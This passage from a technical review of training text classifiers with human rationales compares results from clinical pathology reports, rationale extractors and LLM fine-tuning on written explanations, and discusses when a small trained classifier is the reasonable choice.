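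Metzner and colleagues suggest collecting the label and rationale together for this reason. This may save no time on short texts, since Joshi and colleagues found that crowd workers were no faster when they did both at once. In those experiments, rationales were the better choice for very small annotation budgets, while in the clinical results labels were the better choice for a much larger project. If no unlabelled text is left, which can happen with a rare disease, rationales may be the only information an annotator can still add.

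Small numbers of rationales did not help the clinical models. Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales, apparently for each of ten common cancer sites, to the full set of reports. Overall performance generally fell:

| Rationales added per site | Accuracy, standard | Macro F1, standard | Accuracy, phrase attention | Macro F1, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
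| 100 | 0.884 | 0.555 | 0.898 | 0.583 |
| 500 | 0.886 | 0.568 | 0.900 | 0.589 |
| 1,000 | 0.884 | 0.570 | 0.898 | 0.590 |

The changes are small and erratic. For thyroid cancer, the standard model's F1 was 0 without rationales, 0.226 with 100 and 0.089 with 1,000. Some sites have fewer than ten test reports, so a few predictions can noticeably change macro F1. Only the rationales were scarce in what Metzner and colleagues call a low-resource setting, since the models trained on all 87,252 labelled reports.

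These results don't show that an attribution loss would fail with few rationales. An attribution loss changes how much each word counts in the full report. An extra text only teaches the model to classify a fragment, and the fragments here averaged 14 words. The model can learn that short texts containing "thyroid" mean thyroid cancer while still using a hospital's name or a standard phrase to classify full reports. The image experiments avoided such a large change in format because they kept the item in an image of the same size.

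The standard model reached an accuracy of only 0.801 on full reports when trained on rationales alone, but 0.881 when trained on reports with the rationales deleted, almost the same as when trained on complete reports. Other parts of a report usually contain enough evidence for the diagnosis, so an attribution loss that pushes the attribution of every unmarked word towards zero would be risky here too.

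### Predicting the marks as a second task

A model can have a main output that predicts the label and a second output that predicts which tokens people marked. Both use the same encoder, so training on the marks may also improve the text representation that the classifier uses.

In a preliminary experiment by Metzner and colleagues, this second task lowered macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525 and left accuracy unchanged at 0.881. A similar task had helped the student models in *Evaluating Explanations*, but less than attention training did.

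Predicted rationales may be more useful if they also affect the classification. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a system that detects moral themes, such as care and fairness, in text. It predicts which words people would mark, then gives those words more weight when it combines the token vectors. Removing this part lowered F1 on seven of nine evaluations, and by 0.03 on average across all nine. The largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.60, was on a set of only 132 examples, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

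### Classifying from extracted words alone

An extractor trained on human rationales can select words and pass only those to the classifier. The classifier then can't use a shortcut in the text that the extractor leaves out.

Carton and colleagues compared this design with BERT on three tasks: reading comprehension (MultiRC), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and inference (e-SNLI). The table shows percentage accuracy.

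| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Extracted words, no human marks | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Extracted words, human marks | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best modified version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

With human rationales, the basic design beat BERT only on FEVER, by half a point. The best modified version gave the classifier the whole text again, with an extra vector on each token marking whether the extractor had selected it, so it no longer guaranteed that the classifier used only the selected words. It was the best of 72 versions on MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 on e-SNLI, so some of its advantage may come from trying so many versions.

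A classifier that sees only extracted words is a reasonable choice when people need to know exactly which words it received, even if it is somewhat less accurate. As with other joint extractors, the selected words can still carry information about the label that people would not notice.

### Which rationales to learn from

Carton and colleagues also gave an ordinary BERT only the human rationales from MultiRC at test time. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the rationales help when someone supplies them. A deployed classifier has to find the relevant words itself, so the researchers tested how exactly it would need to select them.

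Randomly dropping about 40% of the marked tokens removed the whole benefit, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the selection had to include more than 90% of the marked tokens for the model to perform as well as it did on the full text. Carton and colleagues therefore trained the extractor with up to five times as much weight on marked tokens as on unmarked ones, which encourages it to select too much rather than too little. This generally improved accuracy, although the effect on e-SNLI was not significant. A similar precaution for an attribution loss is to ask annotators to mark all the evidence, including words they are unsure about.

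On 26% of the MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer when given only the rationale. Leaving such rationales out of training lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. The extractor also became worse at finding the good rationales, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from.

Metzner and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from keeping only rationales with good sufficiency scores. Together with the weak correlations that Kamp and colleagues found, this is a good reason to keep a rationale unless a person can see that it is wrong.

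### Fine-tuning on written explanations

A large language model can learn to write an explanation before or after the label. The explanation is part of the target text, so the loss covers every word of it as well as the label.

Shi, Bian and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (October 2025), using Chinese datasets for tasks such as detecting a writer's stance or the topic of a text. A commercial language model wrote the explanations after receiving the correct label. The table shows average scores on five tasks for three sizes of Qwen1.5, measured in billions of parameters (B).

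| Method | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, label only | 24.0 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Prompting, reasoning before the label | 24.0 | 64.1 | 80.3 |
| Training on labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Training on explanation, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Training on label, then explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Training on both, with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Putting the explanation before or after the label made every model worse than training on labels alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the explanations. If a label has 2 tokens and its explanation has 98, the label contributes 2% of the terms in a loss averaged over all the tokens. Their best method averages the loss separately for labels and explanations, then adds the two averages, much as attribution training keeps L_task and L_int separate. It beat training on labels alone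 by 3.6 points for the smallest model and by 0.3 and 0.4 for the two larger ones.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found a similar pattern in tests mainly on LLaMA-2-7B. They trained the model to write its reasoning before the answer, using 20,000 examples per task. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gains tended to be larger where training on answers alone had given low accuracy. A line fitted to their results shows no gain where answer-only accuracy is about 84%, assuming the slope is negative, as their plot and discussion imply. The maths tasks strongly influence that line, so it is only a rough guide for classification.

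These experiments used explanations written by models, which cost far less than human ones. They also don't show how an attribution loss would affect a large model, because training a model to write a reason doesn't directly control which input words determine its label. For a classification task, training on labels alone is the baseline to beat, and separate losses are the safest way to add explanations.

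### When a small trained classifier is still the reasonable choice

A large model that needs no training may make the whole exercise unnecessary. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, prompting the 32B model gave 80.3 at best, while the 7B model scored 88.5 after training on labels. Fu and Rizoiu report a similar advantage for training when the task was to detect hate speech in tweets:

| Model | Macro F1 | AUC |
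|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted without examples | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted with four examples | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on hate speech labels | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Their full system, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The full system also learned from moral labels and other signals, so the rationales can't account for all of its advantage. On the moral themes, it had a higher F1 than a prompted 32B Qwen model on eight of nine datasets. The Qwen model did better on short descriptions of wrongdoing, scoring 0.79 to the system's 0.67.

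The prompted models in both comparisons are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Anyone starting a project now should therefore first prompt a current model with a definition of each label and test it on a few hundred labelled examples. If it is accurate and affordable enough, collecting rationales may be unnecessary.

A small classifier still makes sense when the text has to stay on an organisation's own computers. Metzner and colleagues trained theirs inside a secure computing system because pathology reports contain protected health information. They also wanted a model that took little compute to retrain and whose parameters they could change. Gradient and extractor losses need this access to parameters, which a commercial model behind an interface usually doesn't provide.

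Speed and volume are also good reasons to use a small model. A voice assistant that sorts millions of requests into seven intents needs to answer each one quickly, and a BERT-sized model can run on modest hardware. A larger model could label the training requests, which would make labels easy to get and remove much of the case for using rationales to make up for scarce labels. Human rationales would then be most useful against shortcuts that more labels from the same source can't expose.
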